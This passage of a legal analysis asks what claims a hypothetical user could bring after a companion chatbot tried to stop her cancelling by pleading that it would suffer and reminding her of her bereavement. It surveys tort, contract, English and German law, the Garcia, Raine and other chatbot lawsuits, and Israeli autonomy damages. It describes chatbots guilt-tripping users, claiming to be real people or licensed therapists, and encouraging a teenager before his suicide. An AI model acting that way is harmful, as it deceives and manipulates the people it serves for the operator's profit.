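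A single plea that resembles what a hurt friend might say would probably not meet this standard. If the chatbot brought up her bereavement every month, the claim would be stronger, but Maria would still need evidence that her shame was severe, such as lost sleep or missed work. (In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, a federal court dismissed the IIED claim.)

The dignitary torts therefore do not fully cover manipulation. Those that require no proof of harm depend on a physical act, and the one that can apply to almost any kind of conduct requires both extreme behaviour and extreme suffering. Manipulation may succeed without any of these.

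### A label without a theory

A court might try to fill the gap by reasoning from dignity itself. *The Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts* (Abraham and White, 2019) argues that dignity offers little to reason from, because judges and scholars have used it as a label for these torts without working out what it means. According to Gregory Keating's review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, the article distinguishes dignity as the respect due to a person's rank from dignity as the worth of every individual.

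Abraham and White attribute the missing theory partly to the common law's method, in which courts develop one cause of action at a time and cannot start afresh from a general principle. They also blame constitutional law. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court restricted defamation claims to protect free speech, and similar limits later spread to other torts that involve expression. Keating finds the constitutional explanation more convincing. He points out that common law courts used the same method while the dignitary torts were growing, yet still turned negligence into a general principle and created product liability.

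The missing theory is mostly a disadvantage for Maria. A judge who wanted to extend the torts would have no agreed principle for deciding where to stop, and charities, advertisers and relatives use guilt too. But no settled definition of dignity excludes manipulation either, and the idea of equal worth suits her case, because the company treated her decision as an obstacle to get around. The idea of rank fits less well, because the chatbot told Maria in private how much it needed her, whereas the hotel employee humiliated Fisher in front of his associates.

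Courts and drafters can still make smaller changes. Simons gives the example of a prison guard who turns off the heating in a cell to make an inmate ill. The guard does not commit battery because he touches nobody, but the new Restatement recognises a separate tort for such cases. That tort covers only bodily harm, and only when the defendant's purpose was to cause it.

Sugarman and Boucher (2021), in *Re-imagining the Dignitary Torts*, propose a much larger change. They would apply one standard to all the dignitary torts, allowing a claim whenever wrongful conduct is highly offensive and causes more than minor harm. As Simons explains, they would not require intent, so it would be enough that the defendant should have known its conduct would cause such harm. Maria would have a realistic claim under this rule.

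Simons objects that the proposal merges different wrongs, turns dignity into an "empty vessel" and would lead juries to different verdicts on the same facts. The last objection is especially strong for manipulation, because Sunstein's definition would not give a jury a threshold either. Legislation would not automatically solve the problem. *A Missing Piece of the Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts* (Sepper, 2019) finds that American lawmakers also often invoke dignity in laws against discrimination by businesses without specifying the interests at stake.

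### Wrongs committed through avatars

Takhshid's main proposal concerns virtual reality, where users appear as avatars, digital figures that they control. One woman reported that another user's avatar had groped hers in Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual world. Takhshid argues that tort law has gradually moved from protecting the body to protecting the self. Courts extended battery to Fisher's plate, allowed claims for distress without physical injury, and protected voices as well as faces. In her view, an avatar that resembles its user, follows her movements and speaks with her voice is also part of the self, so touching it offensively could be a wrong.

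Takhshid suggests that courts could restrict claims to immersive environments and to avatars that closely resemble their users, and that players would have no claim for blows that are part of a game. She discusses a Chinese gamer who complained that other players had virtually slapped him more than 4,800 times. She thinks he would probably lose, partly because he had accepted the rules of the game and partly because his avatar did not look like him.

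Takhshid writes only about wrongs between human users and leaves AI agents, AI-generated avatars and platform liability for later work. Part of her argument could still apply to AI, because it depends mainly on the avatar representing the victim. An AI-controlled figure that groped a woman's avatar could therefore affront her as much as a human-controlled one, but a court would still have to find a person with the necessary intention.

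The argument helps Maria much less. She typed messages to a chatbot and had no avatar for it to touch, and the argument's limit to immersive environments would also exclude her. Takhshid's history of the torts shows that courts can recognise new ways of interfering with a person, but Maria needs them to protect a new interest, her freedom to decide without manipulation.

### Deceit, undue influence and unconscionability

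Other doctrines deal with influence directly. In deceit, which Americans usually call fraud, the defendant must make a false statement, knowing that it is false or not caring whether it is true, and intend the claimant to act on it. The claimant must then act on it and suffer a loss. "I will suffer if you go" could meet this test if the company knew that its chatbot could not suffer and Maria believed it. An American court would also consider whether she was justified in believing it, and the company would point to any notice that she was talking to software. The reminder of her bereavement was true, so deceit does not cover it.

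If Maria won, she would recover roughly the 160 euros in fees. Damages for deceit mainly compensate financial loss, and many American courts refuse to add anything for distress. English judges have sometimes added modest sums. In the 1980s case *Archer v Brown*, a man who had bought shares the seller did not own received 500 pounds for injured feelings.

Undue influence is closer to manipulation because it requires no false statement. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California teacher resigned after his superiors visited him at home. He said that he had just been arrested and questioned, that he had not slept for 40 hours, and that they told him he had no time to consult a lawyer. The court allowed his claim to undo the resignation to proceed. It described undue influence as pressure that overcomes a person's will without persuading their judgment, which closely resembles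 Sunstein's definition of manipulation.

English courts can also presume undue influence when one person trusted another and then entered a transaction that is hard to explain by ordinary motives. Maria trusted her companion, but a subscription of 20 euros a month is easy to explain, so she would have to prove the pressure. If she succeeded, the court could cancel the renewals and order a refund, perhaps with a deduction for the service she received.

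Unconscionability is even less useful. Under this doctrine, American courts may refuse to enforce a contract if one side had no fair chance to bargain and the terms are grossly one-sided. The price of Maria's subscription was ordinary, and courts generally don't treat unconscionability as a basis for damages.

These remedies are modest because undue influence and unconscionability determine whether a bargain or gift should stand. A court can undo a transaction without measuring anyone's feelings, and sometimes without finding bad faith. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), English judges considered a woman's gifts to her religious sisterhood open to challenge even though its head had acted honestly, but the woman lost because she had waited too long. Making an honest recipient return a gift is fairer than making her pay damages for an insult. The doctrine that best describes what happened to Maria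 would therefore give her little more than her fees.

### England after *Rhodes v OPO*

England's closest equivalent to IIED comes from *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897). As a practical joke, Downton told a pub landlord's wife that her husband had broken his legs and had sent for help to get home (Blow, 2015, *Case Comment*). She suffered severe shock and won damages, but *Wilkinson v Downton Revisited* (2015) notes that few later claimants have succeeded.

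The UK Supreme Court restated the rule in *Rhodes v OPO* (2015). The former wife of the pianist James Rhodes tried to stop him publishing a memoir about the sexual abuse he suffered as a child, because she feared it would harm their son. The court unanimously allowed publication. It held that a claimant must prove words or conduct directed at them without justification or reasonable excuse, an intention to cause physical harm or severe distress, and resulting physical harm or recognised psychiatric illness. The judges found it hard to imagine liability for words that were not deceptive, threatening or possibly abusive.

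Maria fails because she has no illness. In the full judgment, available on BAILII, Lord Neuberger saw a "powerful case" for compensating significant distress without an illness, but this view was not part of the decision. Even if a later court adopted it, she would still have to prove intention. Lady Hale and Lord Toulson gave the example of a hostage taker who demands money from the victim's family and intends their severe distress because it is his means of getting paid. Maria can argue that the company used her guilt in the same way, to keep her fees. The company can answer that it expected at most a twinge of guilt. That is closer to the judges' other example, a man who insults a neighbour in a quarrel without meaning to upset him seriously. Lord Neuberger was also inclined to require that distress be the speaker's primary purpose, and a company's primary purpose would be revenue.

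Repeated pleas might fall under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which allows damages for anxiety. The Act requires a course of conduct, so a single plea would not qualify. Courts also expect the conduct to be oppressive rather than merely annoying.

### The German right of personality

German law takes a broader approach. The drafters of the Civil Code deliberately left out a general right of personality, according to *Personality Rights*, an encyclopedia entry on European private law. But the 1949 constitution protected human dignity and the free development of personality. In the 1950s, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) relied on these provisions to bring personality under the Civil Code's protection against intentional and negligent infringements, as the Federal Constitutional Court recounts in *Princess Soraya* (1973).

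In a case about an actress whose picture appeared without her consent in advertisements for an aphrodisiac, the BGH (1971) explained that courts can award money only if the infringement is severe and no other remedy is sufficient. An order to stop the infringement helps only with future harm. The court also indicated that the advertiser might be at fault just for failing to check whether she had consented.

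The BGH (1995) later considered magazine photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco's eight-year-old son walking to school, playing football and on the beach. The pictures were harmless, and the lower courts refused him money. The BGH disagreed because the publisher had repeatedly ignored his stated wishes for commercial gain. It said such awards should give the victim satisfaction and help prevent further infringements.

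This reasoning suits Maria's case. She told the company she wanted to leave, and it overrode her wishes in order to profit. She does not need a diagnosis, and the seriousness of the infringement depends partly on the company's motive and fault. But the boy had an established right to control his image, whereas Maria would have to persuade a court that the right of personality also protects her from emotional pressure. One plea is also less serious than a series of publications against the victim's express wishes, and the company could argue that a refund is a sufficient remedy.

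### Whose intention counts?

If a human employee had sent Maria the same message, the court would look at what the employee intended, and the company would normally be liable for a tort the employee committed at work. A chatbot has no intention that a court could attribute to the company. Replacing staff with software could therefore make a company harder to sue, even if customers received the same messages.

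Maria would have to look for intention among the people who built and ran the system, and a designer's instruction to bring up users' losses would be the clearest evidence. If the company trained the system only to reduce cancellations, and nobody expected the plea that resulted, the company intended to keep subscribers but perhaps not to distress them. If employees later noticed the pleas and did nothing, they at least knew of the risk.

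The outcome in this last situation depends on the standard of fault. In an American IIED claim, recklessness is enough, and consciously ignoring an obvious risk of severe distress can be reckless. *Rhodes v OPO* requires intention, which an English court may infer from the evidence but may not impute to the company merely because severe distress was foreseeable. In Germany, carelessness can be enough, though the degree of fault affects whether the claimant receives money.

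In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trading contracts made by software, Singapore's highest court looked at the programmer's state of mind to decide what a party knew. That works for a program that follows fixed rules, but the programmers of a language model may not know what it will write. Deceit raises a further problem, because one employee may know that the chatbot cannot suffer while another approves its messages without reading them. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the English Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining two people's innocent states of mind.

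A test of what the company ought to have known avoids much of the difficulty of proving intent. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), Ferguson, a former customer, sued for harassment after the company kept sending her threatening letters. The company argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because people are responsible for programming computers, and allowed the case to continue. The harassment statute covers anyone who ought to know that their conduct amounts to harassment, so Ferguson did not have to identify an employee who meant to distress her.

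### Maria's claims compared

The table assumes that the chatbot made its plea once.

| Claim | Maria's best argument | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive battery | The message affronted her dignity | Fails: no contact |
| False imprisonment | The message stopped her from leaving | Fails: no confinement |
| Defamation | None | Fails: no statement about her to anyone else |
| Intrusion upon seclusion | The company misused something she confided | Probably fails: she volunteered it |
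| Public disclosure and false light | None | Both fail: no publicity |
| Appropriation of likeness | The company profited from her personal history | Fails unless courts extend the tort to personal data |
| IIED | The company exploited grief it knew about | Probably fails: not outrageous or severe enough |
| Deceit | The chatbot falsely claimed that it would suffer | Possible, mainly for the fees |
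| Undue influence | The plea put pressure on a grieving user who trusted the chatbot | Possible, for a refund |
| Unconscionability | The pressure was unfair | Probably fails: ordinary price |
| *Wilkinson v Downton* (England) | The message was deceptive and aimed at her | Fails: no physical harm or psychiatric illness |
| Right of personality (Germany) | The company overrode her stated wish for profit | Uncertain: a court would have to extend the right and find a serious infringement |

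## What have American courts done with claims against chatbot makers?

American courts have let some claims against chatbot makers proceed, but mainly claims over deaths and serious mental illness, brought under product liability and consumer law rather than the dignitary torts. The best-known decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death.

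Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots playing fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. According to the complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, left his school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character urged him to "come home" to her. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She later told the US Senate that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human, gain trust and keep children engaged (Garcia, 2025).

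Judge Anne Conway issued the order in May 2025, ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app caused Sewell's death.

### Why the emotional distress claim failed

Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (IIED) without leave to amend, so Garcia could not revise and refile it. Conway reasoned that outrageous conduct in Florida "typically requires offensive physical contact", whereas Sewell had only exchanged messages on his phone and other devices. Conway also reasoned that even if the conduct was outrageous, the company had directed it at Sewell, and his mother was not present.

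The contact requirement is odd, because courts developed this tort partly for cases without contact. Conway took it from one of her own earlier decisions, and the word "typically" leaves room for exceptions. But if sexualised conversations with a 14-year-old are not outrageous enough, the plea Maria received will not be either. The point about Garcia's absence would not affect Maria, who received the message herself. Law professor Eric Goldman asks in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* why Conway distinguished Garcia from her son at all, since Garcia was also suing on behalf of his estate.

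### Defects in the app, but not ideas in it

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat words, images or ideas as products. One court had rejected a product claim against the maker of a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where a man said the app's design had distracted the Lyft driver who hit him.

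Conway made the same distinction, allowing Garcia to sue over defects in the app but not over ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and saying "Uhm". Conway treated what the characters said about sex and suicide as expression, but observed that the alleged defects had made those conversations possible.

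Goldman considers this line illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argues that a developer's design choices are themselves protected expression, and that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks if the government may not require them. The last argument is weaker than when he made it, because in June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify their users' ages.

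The distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check and much harder to apply to "Uhm", which is both a design choice and a word on the screen. Maria's case also involves both. The plea consists of words, but building the system to answer every attempt to cancel with an emotional appeal is a design choice. She should base her claim on the system, and she could point out that the company can fix it by letting subscribers cancel on an ordinary web page, without restricting what the chatbot talks about.

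Even so, this claim would probably fail, because product liability generally compensates physical injury and property damage, not distress or wasted fees alone. Conway also allowed negligence claims, reasoning that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control. Those claims also usually require more than distress.

### Deceptive practices and unjust enrichment

The two other surviving claims are more useful to Maria. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act requires a deceptive or unfair practice, causation and actual damages. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people and that the app presented others as licensed therapists. Conway allowed the claim based on the human-like design because Garcia had alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real. Garcia had not alleged that he believed the therapists were licensed.

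Goldman replies that a character's claim to be real is part of the fiction, not marketing. That argument is reasonable when the user is an adult who chose to talk to a fictional character, but weaker when the user is 14. Maria would have to show that she believed her companion could suffer, or argue that the company's practice was unfair even if it did not deceive her.

Maria might recover some of her fees, but nothing for her shame, because Florida courts generally measure actual damages under the Act by the difference in value between what the customer was promised and what she received. The Act also excludes claims for personal injury or death, a limit that Conway did not discuss.

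Unjust enrichment requires a defendant to give back a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. Conway let this claim proceed for Sewell's subscription fees and personal data, which the company allegedly used to hold his attention and collect more data for its models. The defendants said that he had received premium features in return, but Conway was not ready to find that this was adequate payment. Goldman objects that courts do not normally ask whether the price in a contract was adequate. He adds that almost every business keeps customers' data and uses it to encourage them to return.

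Maria's contract is also an obstacle, because Florida does not allow a claim for unjust enrichment if a contract covers the same subject. Garcia could disown any contract Sewell had made, since he was a minor. Maria is an adult, so she would first have to persuade a court to set her contract aside, perhaps for undue influence.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech and can prevent courts from awarding damages for what someone has said or published. The defendants argued that it barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Garcia answered that the company could not rely on its users' rights, and that the output was not speech because no one intended to express anything through it.

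Conway allowed the defendants to assert their users' First Amendment rights. Sellers can often assert their customers' rights, as a beer vendor did in 1976 on behalf of young men whom Oklahoma had barred from buying weak beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media, which both have some First Amendment protection. Courts protect video games because they communicate ideas, and the defendants had not explained how the chatbot was similar to either medium.

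She also relied on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett suggested that a platform expresses a choice when it writes an algorithm to remove posts with a particular view, but that perhaps no human has chosen to express anything when the platform uses a language model to determine which posts are hateful. Conway thought that Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

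The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. It urged her to permit an immediate appeal, arguing that the First Amendment protects AI output just as it protects expression made with any other tool. Goldman writes that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the court could only sensibly have asked who was speaking. He also finds it strange that the defendants relied on their users' right to listen instead of their own right to publish. He suspects they wanted to avoid calling themselves publishers, which could hurt them in defamation cases.

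Goldman is probably right that the output is speech, because readers can get ideas from a sentence whoever or whatever produced it. But the First Amendment does not protect fraud or misleading advertising, so a company would struggle to defend a false claim of suffering that it used to keep a subscriber paying. A court would find it harder to penalise the company for mentioning Maria's bereavement, because it was real.

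### Settlement and bankruptcy

*Garcia* ended before Conway could reconsider any of this with evidence. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with the company, its founders and Google, according to Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Conway dismissed *Garcia* and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The terms are confidential, so later claimants cannot use the settlements to estimate what such a case is worth.

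Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. Its chief executive also mentioned legal and regulatory difficulties, according to CBS News's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits were therefore probably only part of the reason.

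*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that bid over $32 million for the platform. Disney is to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December. Adult users' chat histories will pass to the platform's buyer, so evidence like Maria's should survive, but the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

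Bankruptcy makes it harder for injured users to collect money. It generally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with unproven injury claims must share whatever remains after secured lenders have taken their part. A buyer can often acquire the business free of earlier claims.

Claimants may therefore need another defendant. Conway had let Garcia pursue Google both as a component supplier and for aiding and abetting, because Google had allegedly contributed technology and computing power that the app depended on. Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any company that licenses a model strictly liable for what other developers do with it.

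### The cases against OpenAI

The best-known private case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his isolation and helped him plan his death. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards such as age checks and parental controls. OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

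Many similar cases followed. On 14 October 2026, Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, filed four complaints against OpenAI, adding to a dozen it had already filed with other lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California's courts have brought many of these cases together in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. One judge handles their common issues, but each claimant keeps a separate claim, so any damages would go to the people harmed or their families. A proposed class action, filed in federal court on 13 October, concerns OpenAI's collection of children's data.

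Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had done so in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising harmful products as safe. Bernard and Hendrix note that most of the states' examples involve physical harm or things that can lead to it, such as violence, suicide, delusions and dangerous medical advice. But the states also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent, which is much closer to Maria's complaint.

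Other states have focused on Character.AI. *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026) lists a Kentucky suit seeking damages and a court order, a Pennsylvania suit over chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, and two Texas investigations.

Money from the state suits may not reach the people harmed. Consumer protection laws usually let an attorney general seek an order to stop the practice and a civil penalty for each violation, but the penalties normally go to the state. Many of these laws also allow restitution, which returns money to customers. Restitution could cover Maria's fees, but someone who became dependent on a free chatbot would have no fees to recover.

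No American court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot maker is liable for a user's psychological harm. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on the merits of a defamation claim, without a trial. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the accusation. The ruling would not help Maria's company much, because a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes does not prepare a user for emotional pressure.

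### What juries have awarded for addictive design

Lawsuits about social media are the nearest guide to what a jury might award, because those plaintiffs also say a company designed its product to be hard to leave. In the first trial, a young woman known as K.G.M. said she became addicted as a child and developed anxiety and depression. Snap and TikTok settled shortly before the trial for undisclosed sums, according to the Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial Over Youth Addiction* (2026).

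In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent and YouTube for 30 per cent. It added $3 million in punitive damages. That month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The New Mexico penalty was more than 60 times the Los Angeles total, but it covered many violations and did not compensate individual users.

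YouTube settled with another young plaintiff in June, before the second trial (Claims Journal, *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children*, 2026). In August, Meta settled with state attorneys general and agreed to sweeping changes to protect children (Wilkins, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, 2026). Such a settlement can help future users more than damages would, but new limits for minors would not help an adult like Maria.

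The Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for addictive design even though users choose to open the app. It is weak evidence of how much compensation Maria's distress merits, because K.G.M. was a child when the harm began, she alleged mental illness, and her award came from a single jury.

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon is a closer comparison for Maria's fees. The agency accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without proper consent and making it difficult to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds to customers. The refunds were limited to $51 each and did not depend on how anyone felt.

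### Why the cases involve death or serious illness

Nearly all the private cases that have made progress involve death, self-harm or psychosis. Seven suits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 concerned four suicides and three people who said ChatGPT had reinforced their delusions. A year later, Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported a suit alleging that Google's Gemini had helped a 13-year-old girl plan to kill herself.

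The law explains part of this pattern, because a death or a diagnosed illness satisfies the injury requirement in product liability and negligence. Lawyers' fees probably explain much of the rest, since American injury lawyers usually work for a share of what the client recovers, often about a third. The *Garcia* settlement was valuable enough for an Orlando firm to go to court over its share, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. A third of Maria's 160 euros is about 53 euros, which is probably too little for a lawyer to take her case on those terms.

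She could try to join other subscribers in a class action, which would make the case worth a lawyer's time. But companies' terms often require private arbitration and prohibit class actions, and American courts generally enforce these terms against adults. Each subscriber might also have to prove causation separately.

If Maria had to sue alone, her best option would be a deceptive-practices claim in small claims court, where she would not need a lawyer. She could also complain to a state attorney general, who is not bound by the arbitration clause and does not need to find a user with a diagnosis.

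## Is loss of autonomy by itself a harm that courts compensate?

Israeli courts compensate people for losing a choice, but only if they mind having lost it. English courts compensate the loss of a few particular choices but refuse to make this a general rule. Singapore's highest court has rejected such compensation in negligence claims. The question matters to Maria because loss of autonomy describes her case best. Most of the leading cases come from hospitals, where the law already has detailed rules about consent.

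### A biopsy without informed consent

Miassa Daaka entered a hospital in Haifa in January 1988 for an operation on her left leg. Two days later, when she was on the operating table and had already received sedatives, staff asked her to sign a consent form for a biopsy of her right shoulder, and she signed it. The biopsy found no cancer, but her shoulder stayed stiff, and both sides agreed that she had a 35 per cent disability.

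In *Daaka v. Carmel Hospital* (1999), Israel's Supreme Court held that doctors had performed a biopsy competently but had negligently failed to obtain the patient's informed consent, meaning agreement based on the facts she needed to decide. To be compensated for the harm to her shoulder, she had to show that she would have refused the biopsy if they had asked her properly. Justice Beinisch thought she would have refused and should receive full compensation. Justice Strasberg-Cohen put the chance of refusal at 50 per cent and would have awarded half. Justice Or, writing for the majority, thought she would almost certainly have agreed, so he awarded her nothing for the shoulder but 15,000 shekels (about 3,600 dollars at the time) for the violation of her autonomy.

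Justice Or began with Israel's tort statute, which defines damage broadly enough to include loss of "comfort" and similar losses. Israeli courts had already used it to compensate a woman for suffering after her husband divorced her against her will. Justice Or reasoned that running one's own life is part of a person's well-being, so taking a medical decision away from a patient harms her even if she would have made the same decision. Doctors also have a close relationship of trust with their patients and know far more than their patients do, so they can easily foresee and prevent this harm.

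He then considered several objections. Doctors might protect themselves by giving patients too many warnings, but they already had a duty to inform patients, and the new award did not extend it. Courts might face a flood of claims, but earlier predictions of this had not come true. Some patients prefer to leave decisions to their doctor, and a court could take that into account in each case. Beinisch worried that judges might award a small sum for autonomy to avoid the difficult question of whether the patient would have refused. Justice Or trusted trial judges and the appeal system to prevent this. The outcome lends Beinisch's worry some support, since Daaka received a modest sum for an operation that left her disabled, and two of the seven judges thought she should have had much more.

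The size of such an award depends on how much the doctors failed to disclose, and on how serious and likely the undisclosed risks were. Daaka had offered no detailed evidence of her feelings, but Or was willing to infer some harm from what had happened to her. He wanted awards to be more than symbolic but not extravagant.

It was less clear what the money was for, because Or treated the violation of autonomy as damage but also wrote that this damage consists mainly of the patient's emotional response. Two British cases he relied on point towards the second view, since both awards compensated feelings. In one, a man whose doctors had not warned him that an eye treatment could make him infertile received 2,500 pounds for shock, anger and loss of self-esteem. In the other, a woman received 3,000 pounds for the shock of discovering a severe disability that nobody had warned her about.

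### Silicone in the milk

The court had to decide this question in a consumer class action against the Israeli dairy company Tnuva. In 1994 and 1995, Tnuva added silicone to its low-fat long-life milk to stop it frothing, which was cheaper than replacing a broken machine. It left the silicone off the label, breached an official standard and at first denied what it had done. Nobody proved that the milk had harmed anyone's health. Tufik Raabi, who drank the milk regularly, brought the action.

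In *Tnuva Central Cooperative v. Raabi Estate* (2011), Tnuva argued that awards for lost autonomy should be limited to medical cases, and that customers had to prove they would not have bought the milk if they had known. Justice Hayut rejected both arguments, holding that the principle applied to other central areas of life and that Tnuva had taken away its customers' choice by concealing the silicone in its milk, whatever they would have chosen. An earlier judge in the case had compared the customers to someone who keeps kosher and learns that a seller misled him about what he has eaten.

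But Hayut held that the award compensates feelings such as anger, disgust and frustration, not the lost choice itself. At least in class actions, a court can presume that people had these feelings unless the defendant shows that they were indifferent. Since the award is for feelings, a claimant cannot receive a second award for distress from the same violation.

This reduced the damages from 55 million shekels to 38.5 million. The lower court had awarded 250 shekels (about 70 dollars) for each of 220,000 consumers. A survey showed that 30 per cent of the milk's drinkers had continued to drink it after the scandal, and Hayut treated them as indifferent and excluded them, which left 154,000 people. Nobody could identify the individual drinkers, so the money went to nutrition research and free milk products for people in need.

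Continuing to buy a product is a crude test of indifference, because people can be angry with a company and still buy its milk. The test would be especially unfair to Maria, who kept paying for eight months, because the plea was meant to keep her paying.

The legal scholar Tzachi Keren-Paz, whom Hayut discussed, would treat freedom of choice as an asset with an objective value and compensate its loss even if the victim felt nothing. He thinks this is especially important for consumers, because companies otherwise have too little reason to behave properly. Hayut preferred the view of fellow scholar Daphne Barak-Erez that such awards would put a price on a right and pay people for harm they had not suffered.

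Hayut's view fits the usual purpose of damages better, but it offers no remedy for manipulation that stays hidden. In Susser and colleagues' example, your friends secretly steer you away from alcohol. Under Hayut's rule, you would receive nothing from them, because you never found out and had no bad feelings about it. Keren-Paz's rule would allow an award, but you could claim it only if you discovered what they had done.

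### Which choices are central enough?

Israeli judges have since made these claims harder to prove. Afik Law's *Class Action (Tel Aviv) 11278-10-19 Yehoshua Klein v. Oil Refineries Ltd* (2026), a translated judgment about air pollution in Haifa Bay, lists three things a claimant must prove: a violation of the core of the right to choose, bad feelings, and a causal link between them. The residents said the pollution made them fear cancer. Three of them did not say in their affidavits that anyone had taken a choice from them, and the judge explained that fear alone is not enough.

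The judgment also describes how the other two requirements developed. In *Shmul v. Clalit* (2022), the Supreme Court confirmed that denying someone a choice does not by itself justify an award. Judges have also refused compensation where the claimant's feelings were weak, for example where customers never consumed the product. In an article that calls this head of damage a "wild horse", Justice Amit would reserve it for serious violations of autonomy and for cases where the law offers no other compensation.

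The core is harder to define. In *Barzilai v. Prinir*, the Supreme Court connected it to a person's right over their own body. That covers Daaka's biopsy and perhaps the milk, which people drank, but it would exclude Maria. Other decisions are more flexible. Hayut mentioned a successful claim by relatives over how doctors had treated a dead man's body, so the body need not always be the claimant's own. In *Daaka*, Or's examples of central choices included a person's home, occupation, beliefs and the people they live with. Maria could argue that ending a relationship with a companion is like choosing whom to live with. The company would reply that she was only trying to cancel a 20-euro monthly subscription.

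### A failed sterilisation and an undisclosed risk

Karina Rees had a severe eye disease and believed that she could not look after a child properly. In 1995 a surgeon negligently performed her sterilisation, and she later gave birth to a healthy son. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had already ruled that parents could not recover the cost of raising a healthy child. In *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), the judges kept that rule but voted four to three to award her £15,000.

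Lord Bingham wrote that the surgeon's negligence had denied her the opportunity "to live her life in the way that she wished and planned". He called the sum a conventional award, a fixed amount meant to acknowledge the wrong rather than measure her loss. Lord Millett supported the same sum but saw it as compensation for the denial of "an important aspect of their personal autonomy", the right of parents to limit the size of their family. Lord Steyn, dissenting, objected that no British precedent allowed judges to create such a remedy and that only Parliament should do so. Lord Hope doubted that the freedom to limit one's family was a right whose loss courts should compensate.

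*Rees* is a weaker precedent for Maria than Bingham's words suggest. Rees had gone through an unwanted pregnancy, which English law already accepted as damage, and the award softened a rule that denied her a much larger sum. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether someone who had lost only a choice could sue in negligence.

The Court of Appeal came closer to that question in *Shaw v Kovac* (2017). William Ewan had died in 2007, aged 86, after an operation to implant a heart valve. According to the New Law Journal (2017), the parties settled the main claim on the basis that he would have refused the operation if doctors had told him the true risk. His estate therefore had a stronger causation argument than Daaka. It sought a further sum for his loss of autonomy.

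The court refused to award separate damages for the invasion of Ewan's autonomy, holding that damages for negligence are compensatory. NHS Resolution's *Case of note* reports that even the estate's lawyers accepted that nobody had ever received such an award in a personal injury case. However, the law firm Weightmans explains in *No damages for loss of personal autonomy* that a patient can receive more for her suffering if knowing that doctors ignored her right to choose made it worse.

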